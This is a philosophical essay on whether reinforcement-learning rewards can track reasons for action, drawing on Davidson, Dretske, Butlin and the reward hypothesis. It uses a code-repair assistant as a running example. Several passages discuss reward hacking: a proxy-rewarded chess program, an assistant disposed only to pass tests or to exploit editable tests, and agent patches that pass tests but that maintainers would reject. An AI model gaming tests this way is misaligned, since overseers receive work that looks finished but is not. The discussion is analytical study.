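# Whether scalar rewards in reinforcement learning can track reasons for action or only causes of behaviour

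## What is a reward signal, and what is a reason for action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number, called the reward signal, and training makes behaviour that earned high numbers more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. Philosophers use the phrase "reason for action" to mean a consideration that counts for or against doing something, such as the fact that a joke would embarrass a guest. People can respond to such considerations. Several easily confused factors determine whether a system trained with rewards can respond to them too, or whether the rewards only cause it to behave as if it did.

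### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard description comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world in two. The agent is the system that learns and chooses, and everything else is its environment. At each step $t$ the agent observes a situation, or state, $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and finds itself in a new situation $S_{t+1}$. The cycle then repeats, and a history looks like this:

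$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The simplest version has two situations, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and recharging earns nothing. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

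A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Learning consists in changing the policy. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and as it approaches 1 distant rewards count for nearly as much as close ones. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and that the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends. Each return equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return that follows, so working backwards from the end gives 2, 4, 8, 6 and finally 2 for the whole sequence. The first action had a reward of −1, but the return for the whole sequence is still positive.

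The value function gives the return to expect from a situation if the agent keeps to its policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

Reward and value often differ. Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. The can-collecting robot's trip home is another example.

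Sutton and Barto also put forward the "reward hypothesis", on which all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected total reward. In practice, they advise designers to use the reward signal to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. The scheme does not require anyone to tell the agent why, either. The agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed or know nothing about it, but Sutton and Barto count the computation as part of the environment either way, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

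A reward function is the rule that computes the reward signal from the situation, the action and its result. For chess, it can be as simple as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

A reward model is a reward function that engineers train instead of writing by hand. They usually train it on judgements by people or AI systems about which of two responses is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers use this method because the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to write as a simple formula, but people can compare two outputs.

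A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants, but a program can earn it without doing what the designer wants. For example, a designer might give a chess program points for capturing pieces as a proxy for winning. If the program learned to capture pieces even when doing so lost the game, that would be a small case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

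### Kinds of reasons

Philosophers use "reason" for at least three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes by the questions they answer.

A normative reason is a fact that favours an action. For example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children is a reason for a finance minister to introduce one. Most normative reasons are contributory, meaning that they count for or against an action without settling alone whether one ought to do it. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on which outweighs the other. The outweighed reason is still a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use the stock case of a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save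 a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise still helps to explain why the person feels that they owe the friend an apology.

Philosophers disagree about which facts bear on what an agent ought to do. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping a light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour, through a coincidence that nobody could foresee. Some philosophers say that one ought not to flip the switch. Others say that a fact counts only if the agent could have known it. A reward computed from results alone agrees with the first view in this case, since it would penalise the flip whatever the agent could have known.

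A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone actually acts. The minister may bring in the sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason for the tax still holds, but it is not her motivating reason. Similarly, someone who hoovers early in the morning may know that he has no time to do it later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He may see both as reasons but act on only one. This possibility is central to Donald Davidson's argument that motivating reasons are causes of action.

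Some reasons only explain behaviour. If a man snaps at his children because he slept badly, the bad night explains his snapping but does not count in favour of it, and he does not treat it as a reason to snap. Othello's murder of Desdemona, the encyclopedia's example, separates all three kinds of reason. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she is faithful, and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway.

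We can always explain a trained system's behaviour by saying that similar behaviour earned reward in training. This explanatory reason leaves open whether the system also acted in light of some consideration.

### The shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the classic example of the difference between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reason. A merchant charges everyone the same price, so a child pays no more than anyone else. His customers are treated honestly, but Kant denies that this shows the merchant acted from duty or from principles of honesty, since "his advantage required it". In Kant's terms, the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

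In *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, the philosopher David Velleman retells the story with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because morality forbids it. An observer would see them behave the same way. The same normative reasons apply to both men, and they differ only in what motivates them. On Velleman's reading of Kant, the first shopkeeper still deserves praise and encouragement, but not the esteem due to the second.

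The difference can show up in conduct too. Kant says that the prudent merchant keeps his prices fair "where there is much commercial traffic". Presumably he has no prudential motive to be fair to a stranger passing through an empty town who will never return or tell anyone. A merchant who refrains from cheating because it is wrong has as much reason to be honest with the stranger as with anyone.

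The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a harder case from Julia Markovits. Someone runs into a burning house to help a child escape, but only because he expects praise and a reward. In one sense he acts for the right reason, because he sets out to help the child, but in another he does not, because the child's life matters to him only as a means. Philosophers disagree about what he lacks. Markovits, like Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, thinks it is the right kind of concern, a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others, including Errol Lord, think it is a kind of knowledge, either that the fact that moves him is a normative reason or how to treat it as one. The same disagreement arises over whether a machine acts for reasons.

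### A programming assistant

Consider a language model whose job is to repair faulty software. Its situation is the description of the fault together with everything it has read so far, such as files, error messages and the output of programs it has run. Its actions are commands that open a file, change some lines or run a test. When it stops, its changes make up a patch, and an automatic check runs the patched program against a set of tests that the assistant has not seen. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe for training such systems, which is a reward of 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 if it fails any. With $m$ tests, and with $o_i(s)$ equal to 1 when the final code $s$ passes test $i$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is a product:

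$$R(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} o_i(s)$$

When the reward is the product of the test results, one failed test makes it zero. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a variant in which the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard notation, in which the probability of a whole attempt is the probability of the opening situation multiplied by two factors for each step: how likely the policy was to choose that action, and how likely the environment was to respond with the situation that came next. Training can alter only the policy's factors. In Xu and colleagues' default method, the assistant makes several attempts at the same fault, and the algorithm credits each attempt with its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight attempts pass, each success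 gets 1 − 1/7, about 0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, about −0.29. With the pass-or-fail reward, every piece of text in an attempt receives the same credit, so a careful diagnosis and a pointless detour both become more probable if the final patch passed. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that fault.

The pass-or-fail reward is crude, but it works when success is measured by passing tests. In their experiments, a model trained with it went from passing the tests for 26.0% of the 500 issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified on a single try to passing them for 34.6%.

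The reason to repair the code is that people use the software and need it to work. That reason would exist even if nobody had written a test, but the reward depends only on whether the tests passed.

### Three questions about the assistant

A single number could represent the reasons that bear on the repair if nothing mattered except whether the code works. The reward would be 1 for code that works and 0 for code that does not. But a patch may also be slow, or hard for the next programmer to read, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that software tasks involve competing criteria that are hard to reduce to a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik have the same worry about reward in general. They consider the idea that a positive reward is a reason for an action and a negative reward is a reason against it. They object that there are normally several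 reasons both for and against an action, and reasons of different kinds, while the reward function supplies one number.

The idea has another weakness. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the relative values of situations, a point Sutton and Barto set as an exercise. A large enough constant would therefore turn every "reason against" into a "reason for" without changing which policy is best. Similarly, a failed patch scores 0 in one of the programming assistant's two schemes and −1 in the other, but it ranks below a successful patch in both. So the sign of a reward cannot make it a reason for or against anything. The number might still represent the overall verdict on which of two patches is better, but not the considerations behind it.

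Whether the reward signal responds to the reasons, in the sense that it rises and falls with them, depends on the reward function that somebody actually built, and tests check only what their writers thought to check. The research organisation METR studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The rejected changes also did not all fail to work, because a maintainer can turn down working code for its style. Still, the gap between what the tests detect and what the maintainers want is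 wide.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives a finer-grained number but does not automatically narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues point out that one function of a program may have a single hard test and another a hundred trivial ones, so the fraction depends heavily on how many tests somebody happened to write for each function. When they trained on the raw fraction, performance soon collapsed.

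Suppose the tests were perfect, so that a patch passed exactly when it worked. The reward would then track the reason for repairing the code, which is that people need it to work, but the assistant might still not act for that reason. Training might have left it disposed to produce whatever passes tests, like the shopkeeper who is honest for profit. The self-play system already mentioned shows how different routes can lead to the same reward. Its designers delete the project's version history before the assistant starts work, because information in it could leak and lead to hacking. A patch copied from an old version could serve users well and earn the full reward even if the assistant had not worked out the fault. One may also doubt that a language model acts in the light of any consideration. If it does not, its behaviour has explanatory reasons but no motivating ones, however good the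 tests are.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. An assistant might begin training with a tendency, learned from human writing, to make software work for its users, and might keep that tendency for a while under careless tests. Its reward would then track the reason badly, even though the assistant acted on it. As long as both pass, nobody could use the test results alone to distinguish this assistant from one that aims only at passing. The two would behave differently when faced with a fault that the tests do not cover, or if they were allowed to edit the tests.

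## Can a reason be a cause, and can reinforcement make it one?

Reinforcement is a causal process in which rewards change how an animal or a program is disposed to behave. If reasons and causes were unrelated, this process alone could never give anything a motivating reason. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers held that a person's reasons do not cause their actions.

### Davidson's challenge

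Ludwig Wittgenstein had encouraged this view. *The Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in the 1930s, treats a claim about what caused an action as a hypothesis, to be supported by observing similar cases. People can usually say what their reason was without such observations. His student Elizabeth Anscombe developed a related idea in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. A man moving his arm up and down may answer that he is pumping water, and that he is doing so to fill the tank of a house. Each answer explains more of what he is doing, and neither seems to describe an event that made his arm move.

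The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these philosophers as holding that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible. Some added that causes and effects fall under laws, whereas there is no law that people with a given reason will do a given thing. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of Gilbert's kneeling.

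Donald Davidson did most to overturn this consensus, with the article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He took an agent's reason to be a favourable attitude, such as a desire, paired with a belief that the action would serve it. Suppose a man wants light, believes that flipping the switch will provide it, and flips it. The light also alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. He turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally, although he makes only one movement. *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, a set of lecture notes, traces this difference to what the man wants and believes.

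An opponent could accept all this and still deny that the desire and the belief caused the movement. Davidson's answer relies on cases like that of the man who has two reasons to hoover early but acts on only one. Both reasons make his hoovering intelligible, so intelligibility cannot distinguish the one he acted on from the other. Davidson proposed that he acted on the reason that caused him to act. According to the lecture notes, the main argument for this proposal is that there is no real alternative. This argument is weaker than a proof, since somebody might still find another account of the "because" in "he did it because…". But anyone who thinks that reasons only make actions intelligible needs to give such an account.

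Davidson also replied to the point about laws. One event causes another however we describe them. The events in the man's brain and arm may fall under physical laws even if no law mentions wanting light. So he could agree with his opponents that we do not explain actions by citing laws, and still hold that reasons are causes.

If Davidson is right, a motivating reason is a special sort of cause, so "reason or cause?" is a false choice. The difficulty is in saying what sort of cause it is.

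### The climber's grip

Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the difficulty in 1973. A climber is holding her partner on a rope and desperately wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. She realises that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief caused her hand to open and also gave her a reason to open it, but she did not drop him for that reason, or intentionally. According to Brewer, it made no causal difference that her belief and desire favoured letting go. Any equally alarming thought might have loosened her grip.

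Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

The climber's slip is a freak event, but an example in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) suggests that even a regular cause of action can fail to be a reason for it. Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very rich and that favouritism does not impress rich people. Yet whenever he has this desire and these beliefs, he cannot stop himself from showing favouritism. Her wealth moves him to act every time, but it is not his reason for acting, because he himself takes it to count against showing favouritism.

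A reliable link from a belief to an action is therefore not enough to make the belief a motivating reason. Reinforcement produces many kinds of reliable link. If it can also produce motivating reasons, that must be because of how the link came about.

### Dretske's account

In *Explaining Behavior: Reasons in a World of Causes* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that learning can create the right kind of link between reasons and behaviour. He started from a worry about biology. When someone walks to the kitchen, nerve impulses make their muscles contract, and a complete science of the nervous system would presumably explain every movement. It is then unclear what is left for their belief that there is beer in the fridge to explain.

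In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) set out Dretske's answer before criticising it. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not behaved, because the cause lies outside the rat.

We can ask what set such a process off, and we can ask why the system is arranged so that C leads to M and not to something else. Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house when the garage door opens by itself as the day warms up. The warmth bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. A guest would also want to know why anybody had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps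 he did it as a joke. Whatever led him to wire it up is the structuring cause.

Dretske thinks reasons are structuring causes. Neuroscience can explain how C produces M on a given occasion, while reasons help explain why C and M are connected.

His next notion is indication. One state of affairs indicates another if the two go together reliably, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. Indication requires no mind, and one state can indicate several things, as the same ring may also indicate heavy rainfall.

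Dretske holds that learning can turn an internal state that indicates something into a simple belief about it. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's nervous system already comes on with the light, but it does not yet make the rat press. The rat then happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After repeated rewards, the state comes to cause pressing. This connection forms partly because the state indicates the light, since pressing would not have brought food so reliably during a state that came and went regardless of the light. In Dretske's view, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so now represents it.

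Dretske explains desire through reward. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) takes him to mean that a basic desire for food is the tendency for such links to form when a movement brings food.

Some physiological evidence supported this picture by the time Lockery and Stich wrote. The sea slug Aplysia withdraws its gill when its siphon, a fleshy spout, is touched. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. Gill responses to that neuron grew stronger, but responses to another siphon neuron, which they had not paired with the shock, did not. The learning changed the connection from the neuron that predicted the shock, much as Dretske's account requires. However, the shock came regardless of what the animal did. Lockery and Stich thought this case similar enough to be relevant, but conceded that biologists knew far less about learning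 from the results of one's own movements, the kind of learning Dretske relied on.

### A bird and a red pellet

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates Dretske's account as three conditions on an output's being an action:

- Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in those states.
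- The learning happens partly because the states are correlated with the feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird eats some, finds them palatable, and comes to eat red pellets selectively. All three conditions hold, so on Dretske's account the bird now eats red pellets because it "thinks" that they are in front of it.

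A reinforcement learning program can learn the same thing by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it compares this estimate with what happened. The difference is called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence by adding $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1.

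Suppose that the bird learns in this way, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that all its estimates start at 0. It sees a red pellet from a branch, flies down, and then pecks. Flying down earns nothing, and eating a red pellet earns 1 and ends the episode. Its first two visits go as follows:

| Visit | Action | Reward | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fly down | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
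| 1 | peck | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | fly down | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2 | peck | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |

The reward is one term in one sum. On the first visit, the reward changes only the estimated value of pecking. On the second visit, the estimate for flying down also rises, although flying down has still brought no reward itself, because it leads to a situation where the bird now expects a reward.

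The number 1 does not itself refer to red, so the update concerns red pellets only because the bird's "red" state was active when the number arrived. Suppose we add grey pellets that taste bitter and earn −1. If the bird's visual system works, the estimate for pecking approaches 1 in the "red" state and −1 in the "grey" state, so the bird eats red pellets and leaves grey ones alone. Now suppose that its eyes are faulty and each state is active equally often for either colour. Pecking then earns 1 half the time and −1 half the time in both states, so the estimates waver around 0 and no selective habit forms. The rewards for eating each kind of pellet are the same as before, and only the correlation between state and colour has gone. The correlation therefore helps explain the habit, as Dretske's third condition requires.

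The bird's link from seeing red to pecking exists because pecking in that state has worked out well, which is a plausible candidate for the right kind of causal route. In the climber's case, no history of successful releases explains why her thought of letting go opened her hand. But the bird's history does not settle which of several correlated facts it has learned to respond to. If all the red pellets are also shiny, a bird that responded to the shine would undergo the same updates.

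### Why should the history matter?

Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to set up the connection when evolution or a designer could do it equally well. The usual reply, which Butlin considers simple but unsatisfying, is that without this requirement too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season. Hardly anyone wants to call either an agent. Butlin suggests one might add that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original design, but he accepts that a full defence would need more.

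Ludwig thinks that if we learned someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still happily explain what they did by citing reasons, although rewards had had no time to set up any connections. When we ask why people act, he says, we are not usually asking about their distant past. Butlin accepts the opposite verdict about a similar case, that an exact replica of a living adult formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

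These intuitions conflict, and neither seems strong enough to decide the matter. Ludwig's case does suggest that an agent can acquire reasons without a history of reinforcement. But it leaves open whether reinforcement can also produce reasons, which is the more pressing question for trained systems.

### Does content do any work?

Ludwig also objects to the order of events in Dretske's account. Dretske wanted to show that what a belief represents helps to explain behaviour. But on his account, the bird's visual state comes to represent red pellets only by coming to control pecking. Its connection to pecking is already in place by the time it represents anything, so the connection is explained by the earlier correlation between the state and red pellets, rather than by what the state represents.

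Ludwig develops this into a logical point. For Dretske, saying that the state represents red pellets means that it causes some movement because it indicated red pellets. Explaining the movement by what the state represents therefore amounts to saying that the state causes a movement because it causes a movement because it indicated red pellets. This is like saying that a bridge fell because it fell because a bolt had rusted. The rusted bolt explains the fall, and the fact that it does so is not a further cause. Dretske also cannot equate representing something with having indicated it, because almost everything has indicated something at some time, so almost everything would then have beliefs.

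Dretske replied, in comments on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, that representation is still relevant to the explanation because it points to the features that were the actual causes. Ludwig answered that we might as well cite those features directly. Ludwig seems right that representation, as Dretske defines it, is not itself a cause of the connection. But his objection does not rule out the more modest claim that the bird is disposed to peck at red pellets partly because one of its internal states correlated with red pellets when pecking was rewarded.

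Lockery and Stich object that Dretske's account cannot settle what the state represents. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance, and some monarchs lack it too. After a few foul meals, a bird has an internal state that all these butterflies trigger and that makes it stay away. This state might represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or anything that looks like a monarch. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske has to say it represents the foul-tasting monarchs, since only those caused the bird to learn.

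That choice fits conditioning experiments badly. If pressing the lever while the light is on brings food only some of the time, the same reasoning implies that the rat's state represents only the flashes on which food came. But the rat can't tell these flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing during both. It seems more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light. However, if the state represents whatever triggers it, it can never be mistaken, which makes it a poor candidate for a belief. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske has found something useful for explaining animal behaviour, but not a model of human belief.

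Human beliefs are also more versatile than the bird's habit. Ludwig points out that someone who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Reward connected the bird's state to a particular movement. It is harder to see how reward could give a state an open-ended range of effects that depend on the content of many other states.

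### The image classifier

Butlin has a different objection, that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers trained AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, by supervised learning. They showed it a picture, compared its answer with the correct label, and adjusted the network to make that label more probable next time. After some training, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin finds it unnatural to call it an agent because it pursues no goal.

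He attributes the difference to two features of supervised learning. The feedback specifies the right answer for the picture just shown, and no answer affects which picture comes next. Reinforcement learning has neither feature. To do well over a whole episode, the system has to exploit its influence on what it will face next. When the bird flies down from the branch, it gains and loses nothing at that moment, but it reaches a place where it can eat.

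Butlin therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction. Q-learning qualifies because it passes credit backwards along a chain of actions. A simpler method that averages the total reward received after each action also qualifies, even if it never represents where the actions lead. A robot with a pre-programmed route through a maze does not qualify, because it has not learned. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally does not qualify either, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

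If we know how a reinforcement learning system behaves in every situation, we can train a second system by supervised learning to copy it. The two would then behave identically, but under this condition Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the effects of its actions. The second resembles the shopkeeper who behaves exactly as an honest man would, except that the two systems differ in how they were trained and need not differ in their motives. Readers who share Ludwig's intuition about the five-minute person will find Butlin's conclusion hard to accept.

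In 2022 Butlin applied the test to language models and argued that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs do not affect its inputs during training. The programming assistant differs because its commands change what it reads next and its training depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. By Butlin's test, its repairs seem to count as actions, at least to the extent that this training explains them. He holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of its behaviour, and the assistant retains much of what it learned from predicting text.

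### Looking ahead, and taking something as a reason

Agency of this kind is minimal, and a creature might have it without acting for reasons. Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

R-Max, an algorithm he describes in the earlier paper, is one example of such a search. It learns one table of the situation to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total.

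The bird illustrates why this might matter. Suppose it has long enjoyed red pellets, so it has a high estimate for flying down to them. One day somebody puts a red pellet on its branch, and it is bitter. A bird that relies on stored estimates may lower its estimate for pecking, but its estimate for flying down stays high until it has flown down again and been disappointed. A bird that searches ahead can use the new information immediately. It predicts that flying down will lead to a red pellet and that the pellet will be bitter, so it stays where it is. Its knowledge of where the pellets are can now lead to different actions depending on how it expects them to taste. This partly answers Ludwig's point about versatility, and it begins to resemble working out what to do.

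Other philosophers ask for more than this. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, argues that a person who acts for a reason takes something to favour or justify the action. He begins with a weakness in Davidson's theory. People can want something without seeing anything good about it, so a desire and a belief may produce an action for which they see no reason. Requiring conscious deliberation would ask too much, since someone who picks up an umbrella because the sky is dark acts for a reason but may do so out of habit. Schlosser therefore looks for a requirement stronger than Davidson's but weaker than conscious deliberation.

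Schlosser illustrates the difficulty with George, who grew up among racists. Racist thoughts come to George when he is deciding what to do, and he may even be disposed to agree with them, but on reflection he rejects them. The fact that these thoughts occur to him or attract him does not mean that he takes them as reasons. Borrowing from Anscombe, Schlosser first proposes that to take a fact as a reason for an action is to be disposed to offer it when someone asks what justifies the action. He adds that this disposition is not enough for acting on the reason, since a person may offer a consideration to others only because it is socially acceptable and never use it in his own reasoning.

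The bird that searches ahead does not meet this standard. It compares predicted rewards, and nothing in its two tables amounts to the thought that a pellet's taste justifies flying down. A language model can answer questions about why it did something, but Schlosser's qualification applies especially to it, because training on a vast amount of human writing has taught it which justifications people accept.

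Butterfill offers a way to keep both standards by distinguishing actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without any view on whether she hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver notice her and wait. Her running is purposive, and there may be particular reasons why she runs, although she is not aware of them as reasons. A rat that presses a lever for sugar may also act purposively, but it is unlikely to think about its reasons. On one theory Butterfill discusses, a fact is among the reasons for such an action if it helps explain why earlier actions of that type succeeded. Dretske and Butlin propose something close to this for learned behaviour.

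Butterfill's distinction seems to describe the result best. Reinforcement can make a fact a motivating reason in a thin sense. The bird flies down because there is a red pellet, and it is disposed to do so because flying down to red pellets has led to food. This is more than a bare causal link like the climber's, but the bird need not regard the pellet as a reason. Whether reinforcement could also produce a system that takes facts as reasons remains open, and neither Dretske's account nor the temporal-difference update shows that it could.

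It also does not follow that the fact is a good reason. Suppose somebody coats the red pellets with a slow poison that leaves them tasting as good as before. Each pellet then still earns a reward of 1, and every number in the table stays the same. The bird learns to fly down because the pellets are there, although it has good reason to stay on its branch. Here the reward is misleading as evidence that the pellets are worth eating. Similarly, training could lead the programming assistant to act on the fact that a patch will pass the tests, just as it could lead it to act on the fact that users need the program to work.

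## Which goals can be written as a reward to be maximised?

The reward for eating poisoned pellets was misleading, but a designer who knew about the poison could correct it by subtracting points for each pellet. For some goals no such correction exists, at least if the reward depends only on the present step. Since 2021, researchers have worked out fairly precisely which goals these are.

### Two claims about reward

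The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, is that for any goal someone wants an agent to achieve, there is a reward such that maximising it amounts to achieving the goal.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a stronger claim, suggesting that intelligence itself arises in the service of maximising reward. For example, to keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from whether it had won or lost, yet it discovered new openings in Go.

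This second claim concerns the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a reward. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, for example, would also need to find and hide nuts. If they are right, a system could become very capable under a reward that doesn't capture anyone's reasons for action, so its capability would be poor evidence that the reward was a good one. The older hypothesis matters more here, because a reward that cannot express a goal is unlikely to track the reasons behind it.

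### Goals as preferences between gambles

The phrase "can be well thought of" in the reward hypothesis is vague. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to replace it with something provable. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Since the agent and its environment may both behave randomly, the preference must also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preference.

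In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the expected value of a single number can represent preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms.

Completeness means that for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone violates it if they think that neither justice nor mercy is better and that the two are not equally good.

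Transitivity means that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A software team can violate this axiom if it compares patches in pairs and picks whichever wins on most of three criteria. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C for speed; B, C, A for readability; and C, A, B for brevity. Then A beats B on speed and brevity, B beats C on speed and readability, and C beats A on readability and brevity. Numerical scores cannot reproduce these preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

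Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Limits on averages violate it. Suppose a company wants its driverless taxi to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. A fast schedule earns 10 and uses 12 units. A slow one earns 6 and uses 10, and a parked taxi earns and uses nothing. The company prefers the slow schedule, because the fast one breaks the limit. Now a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi stays parked. The fast schedule then uses 6 units a day on average and earns 5, while the slow one earns 3, so the company prefers the fast schedule. The coin toss mixed both schedules with the same chance of staying parked, but it reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract case of this kind to show that goals with such constraints can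 fall outside the reward hypothesis.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It fails for people who think that no gain could justify any chance of a catastrophe. Let A be a quick repair to a hospital's software, B a slow repair, and C the loss of all patient records. For them, a gamble between A and C is worse than B if there is any chance of C and better than B if there is none, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

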